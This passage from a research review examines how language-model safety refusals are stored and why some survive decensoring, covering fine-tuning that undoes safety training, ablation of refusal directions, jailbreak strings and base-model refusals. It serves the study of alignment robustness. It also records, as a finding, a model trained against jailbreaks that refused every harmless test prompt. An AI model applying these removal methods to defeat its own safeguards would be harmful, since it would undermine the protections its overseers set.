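If safety training changes so little, further training might easily push a model back to where it was. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have such a tendency and call it elasticity. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, with limited capacity to share among the datasets. When new data disturbs the model, their theory says that its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

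size of dataset × change in fit ≈ the same constant for every dataset.

They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. If a model saw 1,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, a disturbance would move it 1,000 times further from the safety data than from the pretraining data. The real ratio can be much higher. Even if each of the 110,000 safety prompts in Olmo 3's SFT data ran to 1,000 tokens with its answer, the pretraining data would be more than 50,000 times larger.

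The derivation depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. It also treats the model as though it had learned all the datasets together, so it leaves out any effect of safety training coming last.

Their experiments test two consequences. To see whether models resist alignment, they saved versions of a model at successive points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, although some of the gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

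To see whether models rebound, the team trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on far fewer unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster, then levelled off. The initial fall was sharper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this account and suggests that the reversion is triggered most by fine-tuning examples that strongly contradict the aligned model's predictions.

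The researchers had fine-tuned these models themselves, with far less safety training than a commercial chat model gets. The same rebound appeared when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. That suggests the rebound is a general property of fine-tuned behaviour, so it doesn't show that safety is stored more superficially than other fine-tuned behaviour.

Commercial safety training had already proved easy to reverse. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) applied harmful fine-tuning to Llama 2-Chat 70B, which was the most capable open-weight model at its release and which Meta said had undergone extensive safety training. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%) across seven categories. The altered model refused 5 (0.6%), with no more than two in any category,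 and its scores on two tests of general ability rose by 0.01.

Lermen and colleagues also tried 103 requests involving copyright, which their fine-tuning examples had not covered. They report that copyright refusals weakened too, which suggests that the model had learned to comply in general and not only on the subjects it was fine-tuned on. But including these requests raised the overall refusal rate to 1.9% of 886 requests, or about 17 refusals. Five of those were on other subjects, which leaves about 12 on copyright. Copyright was therefore the only category that kept a noticeable amount of refusal, and the only one that the removal had not targeted. Its refusal rate was about 12%, some 18 times the rate for the subjects in the fine-tuning data.

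### Reasoning models

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, which began their answers immediately. Reasoning models write a chain of thought first, so they could in principle consider a request at length before refusing it.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) repeated the ablation experiment on four open reasoning models. Ablation made all four comply more with harmful requests, but it worked less reliably than on ordinary chat models. Some of this apparent unreliability may come from damaged models that never reached an answer, because the scoring counted unfinished answers as non-compliant. Ablation also typically lowered the models' performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, whereas the earlier chat models had lost almost nothing. Refusal in these reasoning models therefore seems harder to separate from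 the rest of what they do.

The team also looked for the point in the chain of thought that determines whether a model refuses. They chose requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and let it continue many times from each successive sentence of its reasoning. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger model R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome, much as the first few tokens of an answer can. On a request about identity theft, the model complied almost every time when it began by trying to figure out how someone might do it, and refused every time when it began by noting that someone was asking how to do it.

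OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually. OpenAI had explicitly trained it to reason about safety policies, whereas no such training is documented for the DeepSeek model. The models also differ in size, so Yamaguchi and colleagues can't attribute the contrast to training alone.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, give reason to doubt that reasoning makes much difference to refusal, even in GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would refuse from its activations at the first token of the chain of thought. Across four recent models, the probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The identity of the first token had almost no predictive value, so the information was in the activations. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. With reasoning turned off, the usual outcome stayed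 the same for 70% to 97% of requests.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected the requests on which reasoning mattered most, while Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests, most of which a model would have treated the same way regardless of its reasoning. For the typical request, refusal in reasoning models still depends on what happens very early.

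*ShallowDefend* (2026) treats shallowness in this sense as an established fact about current models, but it isn't inevitable. In the paper's own model, which learns to assess a request before answering, differences are spread across the whole assessment. *SAVeR²* (2026) and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also report training methods whose effects persist well into a response.

### What a thin layer would leave behind

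If safety is a thin layer, decensored models should refuse few requests, and removing the layer more thoroughly should bring refusals close to zero. Lermen and colleagues' result fits this well. In Sokhansanj's survey, decensored models refused roughly 17% of requests, which fits only if many of the people who made those models removed the layer incompletely.

If safety is a thin layer, it should also be possible to remove refusals on any subject, given the right examples. The refusals that survive should mostly be on subjects missing from the examples used in the removal, as happened with copyright. This would also explain why Kimi K2 kept many refusals on subjects that the edit had not targeted, and why surveys disagree about which subjects decensored models still refuse.

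The surviving refusals should also depend on their opening words. Lermen and colleagues found some evidence for this when they ended each of 520 harmful prompts with words that invite an agreeable answer and left out the system prompt. The unaltered Llama 2 chat models still refused 35% to 55% of these prompts, but the altered 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions refused none. Without the added words, the altered 70-billion-parameter model had refused five. The diversions that Sokhansanj found are harder to explain this way. A model that answers a safer question without saying so hasn't begun with a refusal, so there is no opening phrase to shape the rest of the answer.

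If decensoring makes a model revert towards pretraining, the decensored model should come to resemble its base model. The Olmo 3 results showed that base models don't help with every harmful request, so some apparent residual refusals might be the base model's ordinary unhelpfulness. And if base models already have some disposition to refuse, reverting to pretraining would preserve it.

### Why easy removal does not prove shallow storage

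Much of the case for this view rests on how easily people can stop a model from refusing, but critics can fairly reply that this ease is a poor guide to how the model produces refusals. Wei and colleagues point out that to refuse a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognise that fraud is illegal and harmful, and compose a suitable reply. Breaking any one of these steps could stop the refusal and leave the others intact. Zhao and colleagues found that the internal signal of harm largely survives harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that this is roughly what happens.

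Wei and colleagues' own data support the objection. If refusal were stored in a small set of weights, freezing those weights during further training should protect it. They froze increasing shares of the weights most important for safety, up to 67%, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on harmless instructions. With ten training examples, freezing reduced the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, it reduced that share only from 94% to 89%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. If so, fine-tuning can remove refusal without changing the weights that store it, and we can infer little about those weights from how quickly refusal disappears.

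The token evidence has a similar gap, because two models can predict the same next token while their internal activations differ. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the formatting tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and read the activations there. The further into the answer these tokens were inserted, the more clearly their activations indicated that the content was harmful. The ordinary words of the answer gave a much weaker signal. So a model's activations can still indicate harmful content long after its predictions have stopped showing any effect of safety training.

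The single direction may be only part of the refusal mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, and other components that remained after ablation.

People who hold the thin-layer view can accept most of this. They can say that models learn to recognise harm in pretraining, and that only the link from recognition to refusal, which post-training adds, is thin. Jain and colleagues' results support this narrower claim best, because they measured what safety training changed and not only how easily someone could reverse it. But the narrower claim predicts less about decensored models. If only the link is thin, cutting it could still leave a model with other ways to arrive at a refusal.

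## The view that refusal is spread over several internal mechanisms

Some researchers think that models do have other ways to arrive at a refusal, and that residual refusals come from the ones a removal missed. A toy model with two signals shows what to expect if they are right. Call the signals h1 and h2, and suppose that the model refuses a request whenever

h1 + 0.6 × h2 > 1.

One harmful prompt produces signals of (3, 0.5) and another produces (3, 2). They score 3.3 and 4.2, so the model refuses both. Deleting h1 lowers the first prompt's score to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the model answers it. The second prompt still scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the model still refuses it.

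In general, the edited model refuses only prompts whose h2 is above 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Which refusals survive therefore depends on what raises h2, which could equally be the subject of a request or its phrasing. On the thin-layer view, the surviving refusals should instead depend on which subjects were missing from the examples used for the removal.

The two signals in this model act in parallel. If they formed a chain, with h2 mattering only because it raised h1, deleting h1 would stop every refusal, however many parts of the network contributed. Refusals survive such a deletion only when mechanisms act in parallel. Much of the evidence that refusal has several mechanisms doesn't show whether they act in parallel or in a chain.

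### Cones of refusal directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that several refusal mechanisms act side by side. Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction by averaging activations. Wollschläger's team instead searched for any direction that met two conditions. Adding more of it had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

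In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, whole regions of the activation space met these conditions. The researchers call such a region a concept cone. It contains every direction of the form

r = λ1·b1 + λ2·b2 + … + λN·bN, with no λ below zero,

where the b's are perpendicular directions of length 1. In two dimensions, with b1 = (1, 0) and b2 = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), because the negative part might work against refusal.

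The team tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and measuring the effect of deleting each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew. In the Qwen 2.5 family, this happened faster in smaller models, possibly because they have less room for separate directions. The 1.5-billion-parameter version has 1,536 numbers in each activation vector, compared with 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version.

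The directions in a cone also seem to work on partly different prompts. When researchers tried several directions on each prompt in Gemma 2 2B and kept the most effective, they got more harmful answers than when they used one direction repeatedly with random variation in the wording, at least with few attempts. The refusals that survive an ablation may therefore depend on which of many workable directions someone deleted.

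A cone of refusal directions doesn't by itself show that there are several mechanisms, because deleting one direction can still affect a perpendicular one in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual one, then deleted each in turn and measured the other at every layer. Deleting either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer,

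cos(x, λ) when nothing is deleted = cos(x′, λ) when μ is deleted,

where x and x′ are the activations in the two cases, and if the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. The test covers indirect effects through the rest of the network, which perpendicularity ignores.

Several directions came close to passing this test and still controlled refusal. Each new direction was usually less effective than the one before, but deleting it had much more effect than deleting a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting them together produced more harmful answers with each direction added, and deleting four or more worked better than deleting the usual refusal direction. Deleting several of the usual directions, taken from different layers, brought no such gain. These results resemble the toy model, in which separate contributions add up and the model refuses if enough of the total remains.

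The researchers also showed that a prompt can suppress one of these independent directions. They searched for strings of text that did this when added to a harmful request, and the resulting prompts succeeded 36% of the time. But because they designed the strings to suppress the direction, the experiment doesn't show how much the direction contributes to refusing ordinary prompts.

There is reason to be cautious about the number of mechanisms, because Wollschläger and colleagues used the same target answers to search for every direction. They produced the harmful answers by deleting the usual refusal direction, so the search may have found several ways to imitate that one edit. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that other regions of the model may also control refusal.

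### What the smaller directions respond to

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied what the additional directions represent. They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training against jailbreaks and compared its activations before and after. The training cut the average harmfulness score of its answers to jailbreaks from 0.65 to 0.05. One dominant direction of change predicted whether the model would refuse, and several smaller ones responded to particular features of a prompt.

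One of the smaller directions responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical". Another responded to the name ChatGPT, which appeared in prompts that told the model to play an unrestricted chatbot. A third responded to instructions to begin the answer with a cheerful offer of help. According to the researchers, this third direction is how the model recognises one particular jailbreak method.

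If directions like these support refusal on their own, the refusals that survive decensoring could depend more on a request's framing than on its subject. The surveys of decensored models would have missed this pattern because they grouped prompts by subject. But Pan and colleagues find that the smaller directions matter largely because they strengthen or weaken the dominant one. To that extent, deleting the dominant direction would disable them too.

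The comparison also covers only what the extra training changed. The team points out that it might miss features the model already had, such as the ability to recognise toxic content. The model had been through safety training before the experiment, so its original refusal mechanism may be among the missing features.

### When deleting one direction does little

If refusal has several mechanisms, deleting a single direction should leave refusal largely intact in some models. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found this in the larger of four Qwen3 reasoning models. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request. The ranges cover results from different ways of estimating the directions.

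| Model | Unaltered | One direction deleted | Five directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73–80% | 79–94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 45–52% | 56–92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 2–23% | 34–73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 0–6% | 12–19% |

The 8-billion-parameter model answered fewer than a quarter of the requests harmfully, whichever method was used to estimate a single direction, and the 14-billion-parameter model barely changed. Hadetskyi and colleagues had also found Qwen3-14B unusually resistant, since their edit lowered its refusal rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

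Model size can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5 7B is nearly as large as Qwen3 8B but doesn't write out its reasoning, and deleting one direction from it produced harmful answers to 62% to 77% of requests. Arditi and colleagues got 78% or more from a 72-billion-parameter model in an earlier Qwen generation. Reasoning training may explain the difference, which would fit Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that ablation works less reliably on reasoning models.

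The table may also overstate how much refusal is left. A response counted as a success only if it contained harmful information, so a model too damaged to provide it would be scored the same as one that refused. Qwen3 14B did lose some general ability after the edits, as measured by a multiple-choice knowledge test, and Winninger can't explain why. In the smallest model, deleting random directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 22% to 45%, so some of the large effect of ablation on that model was not specific to refusal. Random deletions had no such effect on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models.

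Winninger's additional directions also fail one of the tests that the original refusal direction passed. When he added each direction to Qwen3 8B's activations on harmless requests, the main one made the model refuse. The next one did so on some requests but soon turned the output into nonsense, and the others had little or no effect. Deleting all the directions except the main one was also much less effective at preventing refusals. The additional directions might therefore contribute less to refusal than the main one, or they might just correct a poor estimate of it. In that second case, the model would have only one refusal mechanism, and the remaining refusals would come from removing it incompletely.

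### Recognising harm and declining to help

A second signal might be harmfulness, which Zhao and colleagues distinguish from refusal. They located the two by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. The few formatting tokens between these positions mark the end of the user's turn.

Activations grouped requests by harmfulness at the end of the request and by the model's behaviour a few tokens later, at the end of the prompt. Harmful requests that a model had accepted produced activations close to those for other harmful requests at the first position, but closer to those for accepted requests at the second. Harmless requests that it had refused showed the reverse pattern. Leaving out the formatting tokens between the two positions also made models refuse harmful requests much less often, which suggests that the decision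 to refuse sometimes forms at those tokens.

In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the refusal and harmfulness directions is only about 0.1, so deleting the refusal direction would leave 99% of the signal along the harmfulness direction (1 − 0.1²). Harmful fine-tuning also leaves that signal largely intact, so both ways of decensoring a model should preserve most of its ability to recognize harm.

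A surviving harmfulness signal could explain why refusals persist on certain subjects. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. If recognising a particular harm could trigger a refusal without the refusal direction, ablating that direction would leave refusals on the subjects with the strongest harmfulness signals.

It is unclear whether the harmfulness direction can cause refusal without the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse harmless requests, but the models in that experiment still had their refusal directions, so the added signal may have worked by activating them. A better test would add the harmfulness direction to a model without its refusal direction. If the model still refused, the harmfulness direction would have to cause refusal at least partly by a separate route.

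Evidence from sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into simpler features, suggests that refusal works through a chain of mechanisms. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They collected the features that affected refusal in each of seven categories of harm, then separated the features common to all the categories (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) from those specific to some.

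Intervening on the common features produced more harmful answers than intervening on a category's specific features, even within that category. In Llama, intervening on the specific features alone had little effect. The researchers suggest that the specific features represent particular harms, such as violence or drugs, and that the common features, which relate to ideas such as compliance and approval, control refusal more directly.

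Intervening on the harm features suppressed the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when the intervention targeted a random set of features. It also lowered the probability that the model would begin its answer with "I", the usual start of a refusal, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Random sets lowered it by 0.06 or less.

In these results, features for different harms feed into a few shared refusal features, so disabling the shared features should stop refusals on every subject. But when Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features they had found, about half of the refusal features' activity remained. Either the refusal features have other inputs or the autoencoders missed some of the harm features. The result doesn't show whether a model could refuse without the shared features.

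*HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, but it reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model begins its answer. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal but leave a strong harmfulness signal. The effect on harm recognition probably varies with the jailbreak. The finding about harmful fine-tuning is better evidence about decensored models, because such fine-tuning makes a lasting change to the weights.

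### Self-repair

A network may also compensate for an edit while it is running. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that when models were recalling facts, disabling one attention layer caused another layer to make up for some of the loss. This happened without retraining, so the second layer was responding to the altered activations it received.

The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network during training and so rewards redundancy. The same study found that some late layers normally reduce the probability of the model's most likely next word. It also found that most layers were only loosely connected, so disabling one affected few of the layers after it.

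Self-repair would change which refusals survive in the toy model. Suppose the network makes up for the deletion of h1 by raising h2 by half the lost amount. The prompt at (3, 0.5), which the edited model answered before, now has h2 = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Its score is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the model refuses. Nothing in the unaltered model's activations would have marked this prompt as one the edited model would refuse, because its h2 was weak before the deletion.

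Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found signs of self-repair in refusal. They searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for autoencoder features whose removal made the models answer 861 harmful prompts. Of the 110 such features they identified in Llama, 77 had been inactive on prompts where the features were supposedly needed for refusal. In Gemma, 1,656 of 2,538 were inactive.

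When Prakash and colleagues removed both the active and the inactive features, Llama gave harmful answers to 70% of the prompts and Gemma to 33%. When they removed only the active ones, those rates fell to 43% and 12%. Removing an inactive feature should change nothing, so they conclude that removing the active features had caused the inactive ones to switch on and restore refusal.

That explanation is plausible, but a feature that is inactive while the model reads a prompt might also become active in the ordinary course of writing an answer. Removing it could then have an effect even if it doesn't compensate for other features. Automatically generated descriptions also link many of the features to punctuation or programming constructs, so at least some may not be specific to refusal.

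Wollschläger and colleagues observed nearly the opposite of self-repair. When they deleted one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other weakened in later layers. Both teams studied Gemma 2 2B, but their results don't necessarily conflict, because a main signal can weaken while smaller features become active. Together, though, the results make it hard to predict whether self-repair would preserve much refusal overall.

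The experiments on refusal also used ordinary chat models, with features switched off for the test. For most of the decensored models that people share, nobody has measured whether self-repair occurs. Researchers could check by comparing such a model with the original on the prompts it still refuses, looking for refusal features that are active only in the decensored version. This comparison would be harder to interpret for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning could have changed which features are active.

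### How many dimensions refusal needs

Other researchers argue that one direction is enough to control refusal of harmful requests, even if several directions can do it. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define the number of dimensions a behaviour needs as the number of directions after which using more should help very little. Until then, each additional direction should make the behaviour easier to induce by addition and to suppress by deletion.

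They tested Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B with up to five directions. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction achieved nearly the full effect in both models. Three ways of estimating the direction worked in Qwen and two in Llama, although the resulting directions differed. This fits Wollschläger and colleagues' claim that many directions can control refusal, but it doesn't suggest that a second direction is needed to remove what the first leaves behind.

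The models were then told to refuse everything, including harmless questions such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Deleting the direction for harmful requests hardly affected these refusals. Deleting a separate set of five directions, estimated for refusal in general, also did little in Llama. In Qwen, it changed the refusals but made many of the answers incoherent.

A model can therefore lose its safety refusals but keep the ability to decline when instructed to. This may help explain why ablated Llama 2 models still gave few harmful answers under a system prompt with safety guidelines. But whether that ability survives depends on the instruction. When Wang and colleagues told their models to refuse only harmful requests, deleting a single direction still suppressed the refusals.

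The contrast between the two kinds of refusal may come partly from how the team estimated the directions. They compared harmful prompts with harmless ones for safety refusals, but for general refusals they compared completed refusals with completed answers to the same prompt. The second comparison might capture differences in what the model had written and miss the earlier decision to refuse. They also tested only two fairly small models, so the result is compatible with Winninger's finding that one direction is not enough in larger Qwen3 models.

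*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes a related case from 11 kinds of refusal, which range from hate speech to questions with missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions for these refusals had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, so deleting one would leave between 64% and 84% of the signal along the other. But adding any of them had almost the same effect. The unaltered model refused half of the prompts in a test set, and adding any one direction raised refusals to at least 92% for both harmful and harmless prompts. The refusals differed mainly in style. For example, the direction for questions that treat the model as human produced refusals that stressed it was not human.

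However, when a model refuses nearly everything, the directions can differ little in their effects. The paper reports a similar trade-off at lower strengths, which is better evidence, though the directions for requests unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. In one exception, the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen 7B's refusal rate on harmful prompts unchanged at 50%.

Adversarial training is another way to test whether robust refusal needs more dimensions. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model learned to refuse jailbreaks while training kept producing new ones. After 50 steps, a fixed set of jailbreaks never succeeded against it, but the same set succeeded 50.5% of the time against a copy with ordinary fine-tuning.

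The effective rank of refusal, a measure of how many directions carry the signal, stayed near 1.24, where 1 would mean a single direction, so refusal had not spread over more dimensions. The best direction for controlling refusal did move, from a late layer to an early one after the first 100 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning moved it sooner but left the model less robust, so an early location doesn't explain the robustness either.

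The robustness at step 50 was also of little use, because the model refused every safe prompt in a test of excessive refusal and gave no helpful answers to 60 harmless requests. By step 500 it refused only 23% of the safe prompts, but the fixed jailbreaks succeeded 25% of the time. Lan and colleagues also deleted the selected direction, or three directions from the same layer, at several points in training. They report that intervening on so few directions could restore refusal late in training, but also made the model refuse more safe prompts and become less helpful.

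Training can make refusal more concentrated. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studied a method that disturbs a model's activations during safety training. After this training, two components accounted for about 75% of the variation in the differences between activations, a larger share than in models with other safety training. Deleting the model's own refusal direction also removed refusal more effectively than it did in those other models.

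Refusal may often be so concentrated because training examples begin in the same few ways, as Labunets (2026) argues in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, repetitive openings led to weight updates concentrated in a few directions, while more varied openings spread the updates out. This explanation would connect the single direction to Qi and colleagues' observation that 96% of Llama 2's refusals begin with one of two phrases. It also implies that the number of dimensions can vary with a model's training data, so results from one model family may not apply to another.

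### Many dimensions, few points of control

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "several mechanisms". It can mean that a model represents many things that bear on refusal, such as the kind of harm, the framing of the request and whether the request makes sense. It can also mean that refusal has several points of control, or places where an edit could stop the refusals. A model could represent ten kinds of harm separately and still refuse them all through one shared signal.

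In the toy model, one deletion can also disable two signals that act side by side. The earlier example deleted only h1, but averaging activations gives a mixture of the signals that tend to occur together. Suppose harmful prompts average (3, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0), so the estimated refusal direction points along (3, 1). Deleting that direction from the prompt at (3, 2) leaves (−0.3, 0.9), and the score becomes −0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.24. The model now answers this prompt, which it still refused when only h1 was deleted.

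Some refusals would still survive. A prompt at (1, 5) has a weak first signal and a very strong second one. The same deletion changes its signals to (−1.4, 4.2) and gives it a score of 1.12, so the model still refuses it. The prompts that are still refused are those whose mix of signals is unlike the average. If refusal works this way, an edit that removes nearly all refusals on a standard benchmark could still leave clusters of unusual requests that the model refuses.

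*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that one direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal removed 87% of the refusals on harmful prompts in Qwen, 70% in Llama 3 and 81% in Gemma 2. In Gemma 2, no direction estimated from a single kind of refusal removed more than 14%. The 13% to 30% of refusals that survived the mixed direction could depend on other mechanisms, though an imperfect estimate of the direction would also leave some refusals in place.

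The low figures for single kinds of refusal are hard to reconcile with the paper's other ablation result. In that test, deleting the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals on safety subjects but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on other requests, such as those that were incomplete or impossible for the model. The tests may have used different mixtures of prompts. Both results suggest that the examples used to estimate a direction influence which refusals survive its deletion.

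The evidence that models represent refusal along many dimensions is stronger than the evidence that many separate directions control whether they refuse. Researchers using different methods have found separate directions for harm and refusal, for different kinds of refusal, and for the framing of a prompt. Yet in many chat models, one well-chosen direction controls most refusals of harmful requests. The main exceptions are Winninger's results for Qwen3 and the independent directions in Gemma 2 2B.

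The surveys of shared models can't settle whether refusal depends on several mechanisms, because they don't record which prompts a model still refuses after each kind of edit. If there were several mechanisms, two edits that deleted different directions should leave different refusals, and making both edits should leave mainly the refusals that neither edit removes on its own. In Sokhansanj's survey, a version of Qwen2.5-32B altered by both abliteration and fine-tuning complied with more requests than the version altered by abliteration alone. Fine-tuning may have disabled mechanisms that abliteration missed, or it may have further weakened a single mechanism that abliteration had only partly disabled.

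### What else the refusal direction affects

A direction that controls refusal may also affect behaviour unrelated to refusal. The clearest example is in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, which tested whether models could predict if shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. The ordinary models never refused this task. The test covered 60 shares over 18 weeks, with five predictions per share each week, and every model got the same analysts' reports and record of a debate between experts.

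The abliterated models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in the Gemma family and 7.4 in the Qwen family, but were no better at predicting the market. They also used fewer words of uncertainty when required to criticise their own predictions. The rate fell from 3.68 to 2.73 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

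Some effects appeared in only one model family. The ordinary Qwen model gave nearly all its predictions a one-week horizon, while the abliterated version did so only about half the time. Both Gemma versions almost always used one week. The edit didn't generally impair the models' ability to follow instructions. All of them produced answers in the required format, and Qwen's scores on the other instruction-following checks didn't change.

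The shift towards optimism fits the idea that deleting refusal also removes some caution, but a loss of caution alone doesn't explain why Qwen became more confident and Gemma slightly less. Comparing edited and unedited models also can't show whether the effects are specific to the refusal direction, because deleting another direction of similar importance might have changed the predictions as much.

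Some refusals may survive decensoring because people could remove them only by making the model worse at other things. People who decensor a model usually want to keep it useful, and may stop before the edit does too much damage. When Wang and colleagues deleted more directions from Qwen, its answers became less coherent. Wei and colleagues had found that many of the weights most important for refusal also support ordinary language tasks.

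## The view that refusal rests on pretraining

If many of the weights that matter most for refusal also support ordinary language tasks, part of what makes a model refuse probably formed before post-training. Some researchers go further and argue that refusal itself starts in pretraining.

This view covers two claims that are easily confused. One is that pretraining supplies concepts, such as harm or illegality, and post-training teaches the model to refuse when it recognises them. The other is that pretraining also supplies some of the disposition to refuse, so a base model would already turn down some requests. People who think safety is a thin layer can accept the claim about concepts. The claim about disposition could explain why some refusals survive decensoring, because undoing post-training wouldn't remove a disposition that predates it.

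### Concepts that post-training puts to use

Arditi and colleagues checked whether the refusal directions of four chat models were also present in the corresponding base models. They ran both versions of each model on harmful and harmless instructions and measured the cosine between the refusal direction and the activations at the end of each instruction. The results were much the same for base and chat models, with high cosines for harmful instructions and low ones for harmless instructions. The direction therefore seems to exist before post-training, which repurposes it.

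The comparison doesn't establish what base models use the direction for. Arditi and colleagues read the activations at a line break directly after the instruction, before the formatting tokens that introduce the reply. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at about that point reflect harmfulness more than the decision to refuse. So the base and chat models may mostly share the recognition of harm. That supports the claim about concepts but isn't evidence that base models are disposed to refuse. Arditi and colleagues write that base models do not refuse harmful requests.

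### Refusals in base models

Base models also refuse many harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful requests, counting an answer as a refusal if it opened with a common refusal phrase. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, and the chat models built on them refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. If the base models had simply been failing to follow instructions, they would have refused harmless requests about as often as harmful ones, so they must have been responding to the harm.

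The rates depend heavily on the prompt, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge. They laid out each request as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and a base model continues such a text with what an assistant would plausibly say. One reader commented that the model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an assistant. If so, the tendency to refuse belongs to the character that the prompt suggests and could change with the prompt.

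Exposure to other chatbots' text doesn't seem to have raised these models' refusal rate. ChatGPT's answers have been common on the web since late 2022, so a rival explanation is that base models trained on them picked up refusals that came from ChatGPT's post-training. But LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the harmful requests. The three models average 48%, so the two newer ones must also average about half.

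It may have changed the style of refusals. The newer base models often refused much as a chat model would, while LLaMA 1 gave short, blunt refusals. When Kissane and colleagues strengthened refusal in LLaMA 1 by adding a direction taken from its own activations, its responses were often claims that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help, which they call "incompetent refusals".

Readers raised further doubts in the LessWrong comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Qwen2's developers had added instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and may have done the same for Qwen 1.5. These models were not trained on plain web text, as earlier base models were. One participant tested Pythia 12B, whose training data are public and predate ChatGPT. It refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt began by describing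 a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, often by claiming to be unable to comply.

Another participant suggested that people often write "Sorry, I can't help with that" online, mostly because they don't know the answer, which would account for the incompetent refusals. So chatbot text can't be the whole explanation, but the disposition models get from human writing may be weak, and it varies enormously with the prompt.

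### Whether ordinary pretraining protects refusal

A base model's disposition to refuse, however strong, can explain residual refusal only if the usual edits leave it intact. In Qwen and Gemma, they remove nearly all of it. Kissane and colleagues nearly eliminated refusals in the base versions of these models by deleting the refusal direction. Adding the direction, whether it came from the base model or the chat model, raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%. Post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base model already had, so ablation removes the refusals from both stages at once.

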